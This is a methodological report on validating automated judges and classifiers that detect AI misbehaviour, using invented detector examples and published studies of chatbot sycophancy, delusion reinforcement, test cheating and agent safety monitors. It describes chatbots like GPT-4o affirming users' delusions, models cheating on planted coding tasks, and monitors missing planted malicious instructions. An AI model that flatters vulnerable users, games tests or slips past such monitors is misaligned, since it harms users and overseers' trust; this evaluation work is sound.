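The ranking needs a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs for each model, labelled by people who don't know which model produced them. Checking the flagged runs takes little work for the best models because they have so few. Ruling out errors among their other runs takes more. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate on a model is below 1%, people would have to read about 300 honest runs and find that the detector had flagged none of them.

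Two government bodies have published parts of such a check for their own tests. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and it cautions that its tool may have missed others. To estimate how many cases its monitor misses, UK AISI, the institute behind the lie-detector study, ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It treats its published rates as lower bounds. Both checks would better support a ranking if they included separate figures for each target model.

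Another approach is to build tasks in which cheating leaves a trace that software can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of coding and command-line tasks by planting detectable ways to cheat. No judge has to interpret the transcript, so differences in how models write can't affect the count of cheats. The method finds only planted cheats, but the runs would also make a good test set for an LLM judge. A team could compare the share of planted cheats the judge catches for each target model.

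## Testing transfer to other products, interfaces and users

The same model can behave differently in different products, and a classifier can make different errors on their transcripts. Either difference changes the share of replies that the classifier flags. When that share differs between two platforms, a team has to find out how much of the gap comes from the classifier before it can draw conclusions about the model's behaviour.

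### A false difference between platforms

Suppose a team runs the invented detector of delusion-affirming replies on a model's programming interface (API) and on a companion app built on the same model. On both platforms, 2% of replies affirm a delusion, and the detector catches 90% of them. Its specificity is 0.95 on the API but only 0.90 on the app, perhaps because the app's users write more fiction with the chatbot. In 10,000 replies from each platform, it would produce these results:

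| | API | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 180 | 180 |
| False alarms | 490 | 980 |
| Flagged rate | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| Precision | 27% | 16% |

False alarms account for the entire gap that makes the app seem to affirm delusions 1.7 times as often as the API. Errors can also hide a real difference. If 7.8% of the API's replies affirmed a delusion, the detector would flag 11.6% of replies on both platforms.

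To expose the false difference, the team needs a local validation sample, which is a set of human-labelled transcripts from each platform. Raters could label 200 randomly chosen flagged replies from each one, mixed together and without the platform's name. They would find about 54 true cases among the API's flags and 31 among the app's. Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision gives the share of all replies that the detector flagged correctly:

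API: 6.7% × 54/200 = 1.8%

App: 11.6% × 31/200 = 1.8%

The difference between these two figures has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so 400 labels are enough to show that false alarms account for at least four of the 4.9 points.

Raters should also read a random sample of unflagged replies to look for missed cases. If they read 300 from each platform and found no missed cases, up to about 1% of the unflagged replies on each could still affirm a delusion. The true rates on the two platforms could then differ by one or two percentage points, but not by five.

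### ChatGPT's website against its API

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT behaves the same on its website as through the API. Most researchers test chatbots through the API, while ordinary users talk to them on a website or in an app. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, trying each of 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on both interfaces. Ten of the opening messages involved conspiracy theories or signs of mania or psychosis.

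Kimi K2, another language model, played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. They used new accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next. For the API conversations, the team used two endpoints that, according to OpenAI's documentation, give access to the models behind ChatGPT.

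Two research assistants and a GPT-5 judge graded every reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, de-escalation, redirection and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. One reply can contain several instances, so its total can be well above 3. The table gives the research assistants' average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

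| Model and interface | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o's negative score was 5.3 points higher through the API than on the website, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. GPT-5 differed much less, showing slightly more negative behaviour and less positive behaviour on the website. Both GPT-5 differences could be due to chance, because the interval for the negative gap runs from about −1 to 2 and the interval for the positive gap also includes zero. These intervals treat conversations as independent, and comparing the interfaces prompt by prompt might narrow them.

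Kirgis and colleagues also report that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The ratio is large because the API score was almost zero (0.02, compared with 0.81), and a few more referrals through the API would have lowered it greatly. The gap between the interfaces in GPT-4o's delusion reinforcement and escalation was clear from the start but had closed by about turn 15. A test with only five turns would therefore have found a larger effect of the interface than a longer one.

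#### A reversal in two months

The opening messages came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had tested the same API endpoints in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own from early October. The GPT-5 judge gave GPT-5 a negative score on the 14 prompts that was about ten times its positive score in August, but by October the positive score was higher by a similar factor. The research assistants' grades for October give a smaller ratio of 2.6 to one.

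The endpoint name gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias, so OpenAI may have pointed it to a new version between the two tests. A change in the judge is a less likely explanation, because the judge was a dated snapshot and GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same over the two months. But SpiralBench used only an LLM judge, so there are no human grades from August for checking whether the judge made the same errors on both sets of GPT-5 replies.

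#### Behaviour or grading error

The audit is good evidence that GPT-4o behaved differently on the two interfaces. The main results stayed the same whichever grader the team used, and random disagreement can't easily produce a gap that large. The cause is unknown, but the website could have different hidden instructions, safety filters or tools, or a differently trained version of the model.

The audit doesn't show whether the graders made more errors on one interface than on another. The research assistants' scores correlated with each other at 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. Each assistant's scores correlated more strongly with the judge's, at about 0.50 for individual behaviours and 0.66 for the totals. The assistants' agreement on whether a behaviour was present at all (kappa) was 0.73 for referral to help but only 0.20 for sycophancy and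 0.13 for harmful advice.

All these figures pool the four combinations of model and interface, so agreement could be good on the website and poor on the API. A useful first check would be to calculate agreement separately for the 280 replies from each combination. The assistants who pasted messages into ChatGPT also knew which interface they were grading, but the judge received only the transcript.

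Fourteen conversations per combination is a small sample. On the website, GPT-4o's negative score was higher than its positive score in all five conversations about conspiracies, but lower in three of the five about mania or psychosis. So a different mix of topics would have produced a different gap. Temporary chats also exclude ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which may affect how it responds to a regular user.

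### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* also compares a product with an API. Moore and colleagues took conversation histories from 18 real users and had various models write new replies through their APIs, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but in 50.3% of GPT-4o's new ones, and sycophancy fell from 62.2% to 35.5%.

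Moore and colleagues suggest that the original chatbots may have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacks. However, they picked these conversations because the original replies showed the behaviour. New replies would show it less often even if the product had not changed, so the gap overstates any effect of the product. Replaying randomly chosen conversations would give a fairer estimate. The selection may also explain why GPT-4o looks better through the API here but worse in the Princeton audit, although the two studies used different versions of it.

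Conversation length also affects the results. For every 100 earlier messages the researchers added to GPT-5.4's context, delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points, and expressions of romantic or platonic attachment rose by about six. These estimates adjust for how often the behaviour had appeared earlier in the conversation.

The increases could come from the model, the judge or both. The chat-log study checked the judge with only three earlier messages. If the *DelusionEval* judge is also given the added messages, a long romantic conversation might make it more likely to label an ambiguous reply as romantic. A team could test this by giving the judge the same small number of earlier messages at every conversation length and checking whether the increase remains. Human labels for a sample of replies at each length would be better, because some replies can't be understood without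 the earlier messages.

### Simulated users and real ones

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test of how chatbots respond to users with mental health problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. The study covered nine chatbots and 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

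An LLM judge scores each exchange for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. It reads only the user's message and the reply, not the earlier conversation. Its scores still rose as the conversations went on, and this can't be because the judge had a longer context. However, the judge can't take account of earlier messages that change a reply's meaning.

To validate the judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings to 375 exchanges. The correlation was 0.49 between a single doctor and the judge, and 0.41 between two doctors. The judge therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. The correlations are little help in estimating how many errors the judge would make at a particular cutoff, because the researchers drew roughly equal numbers of exchanges from each of the judge's ten score levels and subtracted each doctor's average score from that doctor's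 ratings.

The correlations also pool all nine chatbots, with only about 42 exchanges from each. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.69, so the study can't show whether the judge works equally well on every chatbot.

A psychiatrist on the research team separately scored 270 whole conversations. The intraclass correlation between the psychiatrist's scores and the judge's was 0.73. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this absolute agreement, but they used ICC(3,1), which normally measures consistency, so the judge could still be systematically stricter or more lenient than the psychiatrist.

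#### Are the simulated users realistic enough?

The doctors also rated how realistic the simulated users' messages were. They judged that 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial. This is reassuring about individual messages, but a classifier's error rates depend on the whole mix of conversations on a platform.

A specificity measured on simulated patients is probably too high for a live product. Simulated users with psychosis are always meant to be sincere, but on a real platform some people who write about secret messages are working on a novel, and the judge in the chat-log study had trouble telling roleplay from sincere statements. Real conversations can also be far longer than ten turns.

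SIM-VAIL also accessed all nine chatbots through APIs, without the features that a consumer product may add. Before using the judge on such a product, a team would need to label some of the product's real conversations from many users.

### New languages and shorter transcripts

The largest drop in this section comes from PAN 2026, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same test data. One task was to label an AI's written reasoning as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa classifier had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.834 on validation data but only 0.448 on the test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the labels were balanced, so the classifier was no better than chance.

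The validation data resembled the training data, but the test data were very different.

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reasoning steps | 40 to 56 | 5 |
| Typical length in characters | 8,000 to 12,000 | 424 |
| Languages | 1 | More than 15 |

The drop in macro F1 doesn't show how badly the classifier transfers to new languages, because the texts also became about 20 times shorter. A different balance of safe and unsafe items could also have affected the score. To separate the effects of language and length, a team could test the classifier on short texts in the original language and long texts in the new ones. Condrey also describes a shift from mathematics to business and other subjects, but that was in a separate task of telling human solutions from AI ones.

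The other systems that Condrey scored on both datasets also did worse on the test. A simple term-frequency classifier fell from 0.793 to 0.500, and a rule that looked for refusals fell from 0.624 to 0.350. Condrey isn't quite right that the model with the best validation score had the worst test score, since two of the other systems scored lower. But the term-frequency classifier did beat XLM-RoBERTa on the test, so choosing between them by validation score would have picked the wrong one.

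Condrey got better results by splitting the task into two questions that depend less on the style of the text. Condrey used a language model to classify whether the user's request was harmful, and phrase patterns in 22 languages to detect whether the AI had refused. This method scored 0.640 on the test, or 0.660 when combined with other signals. The winning team scored 0.75.

A validation set from the same source as the training data can't reveal this kind of failure. Each new language needs its own labelled sample and raters who read that language well. The chat-log study's error rates, for example, apply only to English.

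### Transcripts with tool calls

Besides writing replies, AI agents search the web, run code and operate other software, and a codebook written for chat may have no rules for these actions. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains safety classifiers for several kinds of transcript, lists failures that occur only in agents, such as choosing the right tool but giving it unsafe instructions, or acting on a false result without checking it. The final message to the user can look harmless in both cases.

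Classifiers developed for chat can miss many of these failures. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of the malicious instructions planted in an agent benchmark, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10% respectively. A team that checked only false-alarm rates would have concluded that the classifier transferred well. If violations were equally common on both platforms, the agent would look safer than the chatbot.

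Even a classifier built for agents may not transfer to other agent tasks. *OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, which checks the actions of agents that operate a computer. DeAction was 58% accurate on the paper's benchmark, compared with a reported 84% on an earlier one. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how they define the labels, so poor transfer isn't the only cause of the gap.

A classifier's accuracy can also depend on whether it judges complete transcripts or single steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports on a classifier whose agent-specific training made it better than its base model at judging complete transcripts but worse at judging single steps. A team that wants to stop an agent before it acts needs error rates for single steps, which validation on complete transcripts doesn't provide.

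### What to do when transfer fails

A team whose classifier makes different errors on a new platform has four main options.

| Option | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the threshold | The classifier still ranks local items well, but its scores run too high or too low | Local labels for choosing the threshold, and separate ones for validating it |
| Correct each platform's rate | The team needs a rate and can tolerate errors on individual items | Random samples of flagged and unflagged items from each platform |
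| Revise the codebook | Local raters disagree, or the codebook has no rule for what they find | A new pilot, then new labels and a new validation on every platform |
| Decline to compare | There are no local labels, or the behaviour means something different on each platform | Separate results, with the reason for not comparing them |

On the invented companion app, the team could raise the detector's threshold until its specificity is back to 0.95. The detector's sensitivity would fall, perhaps to 0.80, and it would flag 6.5% of the app's replies, close to the API's 6.7%. The team has to choose the new threshold using human labels. If it picked the threshold that made the flagged rates match, it would be assuming that the chatbot behaves the same on both platforms, which is what it is trying to find out.

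Correcting the rates works only with local error rates. With the app's own specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right prevalence:

(0.116 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 2.0%.

With the specificity from the API, it gives

(0.116 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 7.8%.

The app would then appear to affirm delusions almost four times as often as the API, a larger false difference than the one in the uncorrected rates.

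Local error rates also have to be precise. If the team measured the app's specificity on 500 replies that don't affirm a delusion, the corrected prevalence would be uncertain by about 3.3 percentage points either way. If the team instead labelled 200 flagged replies, it could estimate the share of all replies that are correctly flagged to within about 0.6 points. For a rare behaviour, that is a much better use of the raters' time, although the team would still need a separate sample to estimate missed cases. Neither method improves individual labels, so five in six of the app's flags would still be wrong.

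If raters can't agree on what counts as the behaviour, a new threshold or a correction won't help. Suppose the app's chatbot plays a prophet at the user's request, and raters disagree about whether its replies affirm a delusion. The team then needs a rule for roleplay and has to relabel the API transcripts under it, because comparing new app labels with API labels based on the old definition would create another false difference.

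Sometimes it is better not to compare platforms. A percentage of chat replies and a percentage of an agent's tool calls measure different things, even if both are accurate. It is also better not to compare platforms if one platform's transcripts are private and nobody can label them. The team can still follow each platform over time with its own frozen transcripts, and publish the two series without ranking the platforms.

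## Setting pass marks and reporting the result

A pass mark is the score a classifier must reach in validation before the team will use it. To set one, the team should first consider the different kinds of harm done by passing a bad classifier and rejecting a good one. It should then run a small pilot, work out how often a good and a bad classifier would pass, and fix the mark before the main study. If it waits until it has seen the results, it can too easily justify accepting 84% when it had meant to require 85%.

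### How often a good classifier would fail

Suppose a team wants to use the invented detector of delusion-affirming replies to pick out replies for human reviewers. The team would be satisfied with a sensitivity of 0.90, but at 0.80 the detector would miss twice as many cases, and the team would rather improve it before using it. The team plans to collect 50 true cases and require the detector to find at least 45, or 90%.

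If the detector's sensitivity is p, it catches at least k of n true cases with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n.

| Pass mark | Passes if sensitivity is 0.90 | Passes if sensitivity is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 62% | 5% |
| 43 of 50 | 88% | 19% |
| 42 of 50 | 94% | 31% |
| 69 of 80 | 90% | 10% |
| 86 of 100 | 93% | 8% |

On a 50-case test, a pass mark of 45 would reject a good detector 38% of the time. Lowering the mark to 43 would mostly fix this, but nearly one in five bad detectors would then pass. Zhu and Zhang advise setting a pass mark only if a good instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%. No pass mark on 50 cases meets both conditions, and a test needs slightly more than 80 cases to do so.

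If the team can get only 50 cases, the best pass mark depends on how bad it is to pass a bad detector compared with rejecting a good one. If half of the detectors that teams test are good, the best mark is 43 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 45 when passing a bad detector is five times as bad.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and the reference labels are right. If the 100 true cases come four to a conversation and the detector's errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the cases contain about as much information as 53 independent ones. If five of the 100 are mislabelled and don't show the behaviour, a detector that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and correctly leaves those five unflagged will flag at least 86 of the 100 only about half the time.

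A simulation can handle both problems. The team draws whole conversations from the pilot at random, adds rater errors at the rate estimated from the pilot, generates the detector's labels from an assumed sensitivity, and applies the pass mark. It repeats this several thousand times for a good detector and again for a bad one.

### What the pilot has to measure

The pilot provides the inputs for the simulation: how common the behaviour is, how often raters disagree and how often the classifier's labels change on a repeat run. Without them, a team can easily set a mark that almost nothing could pass. If a classifier normally changes 4% of its labels between runs, a rule allowing at most four changes in 200 would reject it about nine times in ten.

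Zhu and Zhang made this mistake with their 99% requirement for repeated rankings. The pilot that finally exposed it cost three yuan. They also simulated keeping a strict requirement by combining several calls to the judge into one ranking and testing whether two combined rankings match. In the simulation, the two rankings matched exactly 98% of the time with five calls each and 99.9% of the time with nine. The team has to fix the number of calls in advance, because otherwise it could keep rerunning the judge until the rankings matched.

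Pilots often include planted cases because real ones are scarce. The planted cases should vary in kind as well as severity. When Zhu and Zhang planted arithmetic errors of known size, the judge found larger errors no easier to detect in four of the five error types. A detector tested only on extreme examples of one kind of delusion could look better than it is.

### Different uses need different marks

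A team that only ranks models can tolerate many errors if they are equally common across models. Its pass mark should limit the difference in error rates between models. For two models with true rates of 2% and 4%, the invented detector's flagged rates differ by only 1.7 points. If its specificity were about 1.7 points lower on the first model, it would flag both at about the same rate.

For a published rate, the pass mark should be a maximum width for the interval around the corrected rate, such as one percentage point either side. The classifier needs no minimum sensitivity, because a random sample of human labels from the same platform can remove its bias.

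When a detector's flags go to human reviewers, its pass marks depend on the sensitivity required and on how many flags the reviewers can read. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 replies are true cases and the detector catches 180 of them. If the reviewers can read 700 flags per 10,000 replies, the detector can raise at most 520 false alarms, so its specificity must be at least 94.7%. A precision of 27% is acceptable for human review but far too low for suspending accounts automatically.

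A safety claim should rely on the worst value that is plausible given the data. The detector must catch at least 88 of 100 true cases for the lower end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity to be above 0.80. A detector with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would do this 80% of the time. Claims about missed cases are harder to support. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged replies affirm a delusion, raters would have to read about 3,000 unflagged replies and find none that do. The invented detector would almost certainly fail this test, since about one in 470 of its unflagged replies affirms a delusion.

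### What published protocols leave out

Four recent papers offer checklists for validating or reporting on LLM judges. They overlap surprisingly little.

| | Norman and colleagues | Ayyagari | Zhu and Zhang | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with human labels | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Measure agreement among human raters | No | No | No | No |
| Report misses and false alarms separately | No | No | No | Yes |
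| Repeat runs | At least 3 | At least 5 | Yes, number not set | No |
| Record the exact version and settings | Temperature only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use judges from two model families | No | Yes | No | No |
| Simulate pass marks first | No | No | Yes | No |
| Test transfer to other target models or products | Two benchmarks | No | No | No |

Norman and colleagues' Minimum Viable Validation Protocol has five steps. The first four are their recommendations on chance correction, answer order, repeat runs and contrasting benchmarks. The fifth requires any judge whose test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95 to choose each position less than 60% of the time when every pair appears in both orders. This step does not cover a judge with a reliability of 0.94, however strong its position bias, so it is better to apply the 60% limit to every judge. The protocol sets no minimum kappa and has no step for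 checking the judge again later.

Ayyagari's eight rules for leaderboards include reporting the share of items whose verdict ever changed, how often those verdicts changed, and the full table of scores from every run. Two neighbouring models count as tied unless their order holds in at least 97.5% of resamples. Ayyagari acknowledges that the study didn't compare the judges with human raters or test whether the judges' verdicts were right.

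The checklist by Zhu and Zhang has 24 items, and "unmeasured" is an acceptable answer to any of them. One item records how firmly the team has fixed the judge's identity: by model name only, by a dated snapshot, or by running known weights on its own server. Another asks the team to test each setting it relies on, because providers' documentation was wrong in four instances. One provider rejected a temperature of 0. The checklist doesn't cover human raters, probably because Zhu and Zhang used arithmetic problems with exact answers. A team labelling flattery has no exact answers to check against, so it needs to add items on human raters.

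Rao and Callison-Burch are the most thorough on reporting. They list 11 items to report, including the four counts, how missing labels were treated and whether a figure pools several behaviours. But they assume that the human labels are reliable, which they admit is doubtful for subjective tasks.

A team could therefore follow all four protocols and still score its classifier against labels that a second group of raters wouldn't reproduce. It could also test the classifier on only one product. These two omissions matter more than whether the team does three repeat runs or five.

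### What official bodies ask for

The most relevant official document is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It is the network's first guidance of this kind, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

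The guidance says evaluators should validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and do the same for language models that scan transcripts for behaviours such as cheating on a test. They should also check the judge for bias, keep its logs, and record the model version, provider and settings. The guidance suggests using several judges and prediction-powered inference as optional extras. It doesn't specify how many items to label, which agreement measure to use or what score is good enough.

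It also excludes much of what behavioural classifiers are used for, including propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the prompts and settings of the model under test and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, though it adds that the size of the tuning set usually matters more than its percentage. This split would be poor for validating a detector of rare behaviour because it leaves few true cases for the final evaluation. With 2,500 random replies and 2% prevalence, a 30% share is 750 replies, of which about 15 would be true cases.

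The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's practices are voluntary. The EU comes closer to a requirement, because its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the network's guidance notes, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A validation study of the classifier would be natural evidence for all three, but teams still have to choose their own pass marks.

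### A complete plan for the invented detector

Suppose the team will use the detector to select replies for human review on three platforms: a model's API, a companion app built on the same model, and a second model's API. In the main study, two of three raters label each reply, and the third labels it only if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote can't change a label on which two raters agree.

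| Stage | Replies | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on all three platforms, with three raters per reply | 400 | 1,200 |
| Main study on the first API, in random order until raters have found 100 true cases | about 5,000 | 10,050 |
| Companion app | 200 flagged, 800 unflagged | 2,030 |
| Second model | 200 flagged, 800 unflagged | 2,030 |
| Raters relabel some replies after a month | 200 | 400 |
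| Total | | 15,710 |

At one minute per label, this takes about 262 hours, or 87 for each rater. The team uses the pilot to revise the codebook, choose the cutoff and simulate the pass marks, and then freezes everything.

For the repeat tests, the team stores 200 replies from the main study, including many borderline ones. The detector labels them five times on the first day, once the next day, once after a week and then monthly for a year. The repeat tests and the other stages together require about 15,000 calls to the detector.

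| Check | Mark | Good detector passes | Bad detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the first API | At least 86 of 100 true cases flagged | 93% (sensitivity 0.90) | 8% (0.80) |
| Specificity on the first API | At most 5.5% of other replies flagged | 95% (specificity 0.95) | 7% (0.94) |
| Repeatability | At most 13 of 200 labels change between the first two runs | 97% (flip rate 4%) | 6% (10%) |
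| Missed cases on each other platform | At most 4 true cases among 800 unflagged replies | 97% (sensitivity 0.90) | 7% (0.50) |

The check on the other platforms is deliberately rough. It would usually reveal a fall in sensitivity to 0.50, but a detector whose sensitivity had fallen to 0.80 would still pass about 74% of the time. Detecting smaller falls reliably would need another main study on each platform.

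Passing all the marks is harder than passing any one of them. If the results are independent, a good detector has only about an 80% chance of passing all five tests (the last row counts as two). The team should decide in advance what each failure means. For example, a failure on the companion app could rule out using the detector there without affecting its use on the first API.

#### If the budget halves

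The first thing to cut is the second reading of replies that the detector did not flag and the first rater marked as harmless. A second rater would still read every flagged reply, every reply the first rater marked as a true case, and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing why each was chosen. This reduces the total to about 10,100 labels. Cases that both the detector and the first rater miss are then left out of the count, which makes sensitivity look too high, but the random tenth gives a rough estimate of how many there are.

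Next, the team can drop the second model and make no claims about it, which leaves about 8,800 labels. Stopping the main study at 80 true cases brings the total to about 7,600, slightly under half, and changes the pass mark to 69. The team shouldn't go much below 80 cases, because the mark would no longer separate good detectors from bad ones. The team should cut the pilot last, since every mark depends on it.

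### A model report entry

Error rates are most useful when reported next to the results they affect. Microsoft (2026) describes a scanning tool that automatically shows the scorer's measured accuracy alongside the results of an attack on an AI system, provided someone has already evaluated that exact scoring configuration.

An entry for the invented detector might look like this, with invented results:

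| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Chatbot reply affirms a user's delusional belief; codebook version 1.2 |
| Classifier | Dated judge snapshot, prompt version 7, temperature 0, three earlier messages, cutoff 7, one run per reply |
| Intended use | Choosing replies for human review |
| Main sample | 4,930 random replies from the first API, collected in March |
| Raters | Three, trained on the pilot; both first raters said yes to 84 replies, both said no to 4,812 and they split on 34; kappa 0.83, agreement on yes 83% |
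| Reference label | Majority of three; 100 true cases |
| Detector's counts | 88 true cases flagged, 12 missed; 251 false alarms, 4,579 correctly unflagged |
| Sensitivity | 88% (95% interval 80% to 93%) |
| Specificity | 94.8% (94.1% to 95.4%) |
| Precision | 26% at 2% prevalence |
| Missing labels | 12 replies, counted as unflagged |
| Repeatability | 8 of 200 labels changed on the same day, 9 the next day |
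| Companion app | 31 of 200 flags correct; 3 true cases among 800 unflagged replies; passed |
| Second model | 54 of 200 flags correct; 6 true cases among 800 unflagged replies; failed |
| Pass marks | Fixed after the pilot and before the main study; no changes |
| Not validated for | The second model, languages other than English, decisions about individual users |

The entry gives the failed check as much space as the ones that passed. It also includes the counts, so readers can calculate other statistics. The intervals treat replies as independent, so they are too narrow if many replies came from the same conversations.

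### When to validate again

A new judge model, prompt or cutoff requires a new comparison with the human labels. Those labels don't depend on the classifier, so the new version can be tested on the same 4,930 replies without more human rating, provided nobody used those replies to tune it.

A new target model or product needs its own local sample, which in this plan means another 1,000 replies. The results for the old platforms remain valid.

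Changing the codebook requires the most rework, because it can make the reference labels wrong as well as the classifier. If the change adds a rule, such as one about roleplay, raters have to relabel every reply the rule could affect, on every platform, and the classifier needs a matching prompt. Correcting a typo doesn't require either step.

A shift in prevalence is harder to notice because the first sign is usually a change in the flagged rate, which a change in the classifier's error rates could also cause. Suppose the detector's flagged rate on the first API rises from 6.7% to 8.4%. Prevalence may have doubled from 2% to 4%, or specificity may have fallen from 95% to about 93.3%. In the first case, 43% of flags would be correct, and in the second only 21%. Labelling 200 new flags is enough to tell the two apart. If prevalence has changed and the error rates haven't, the team only has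 to recalculate precision. If specificity has fallen, the team has to validate the detector again.
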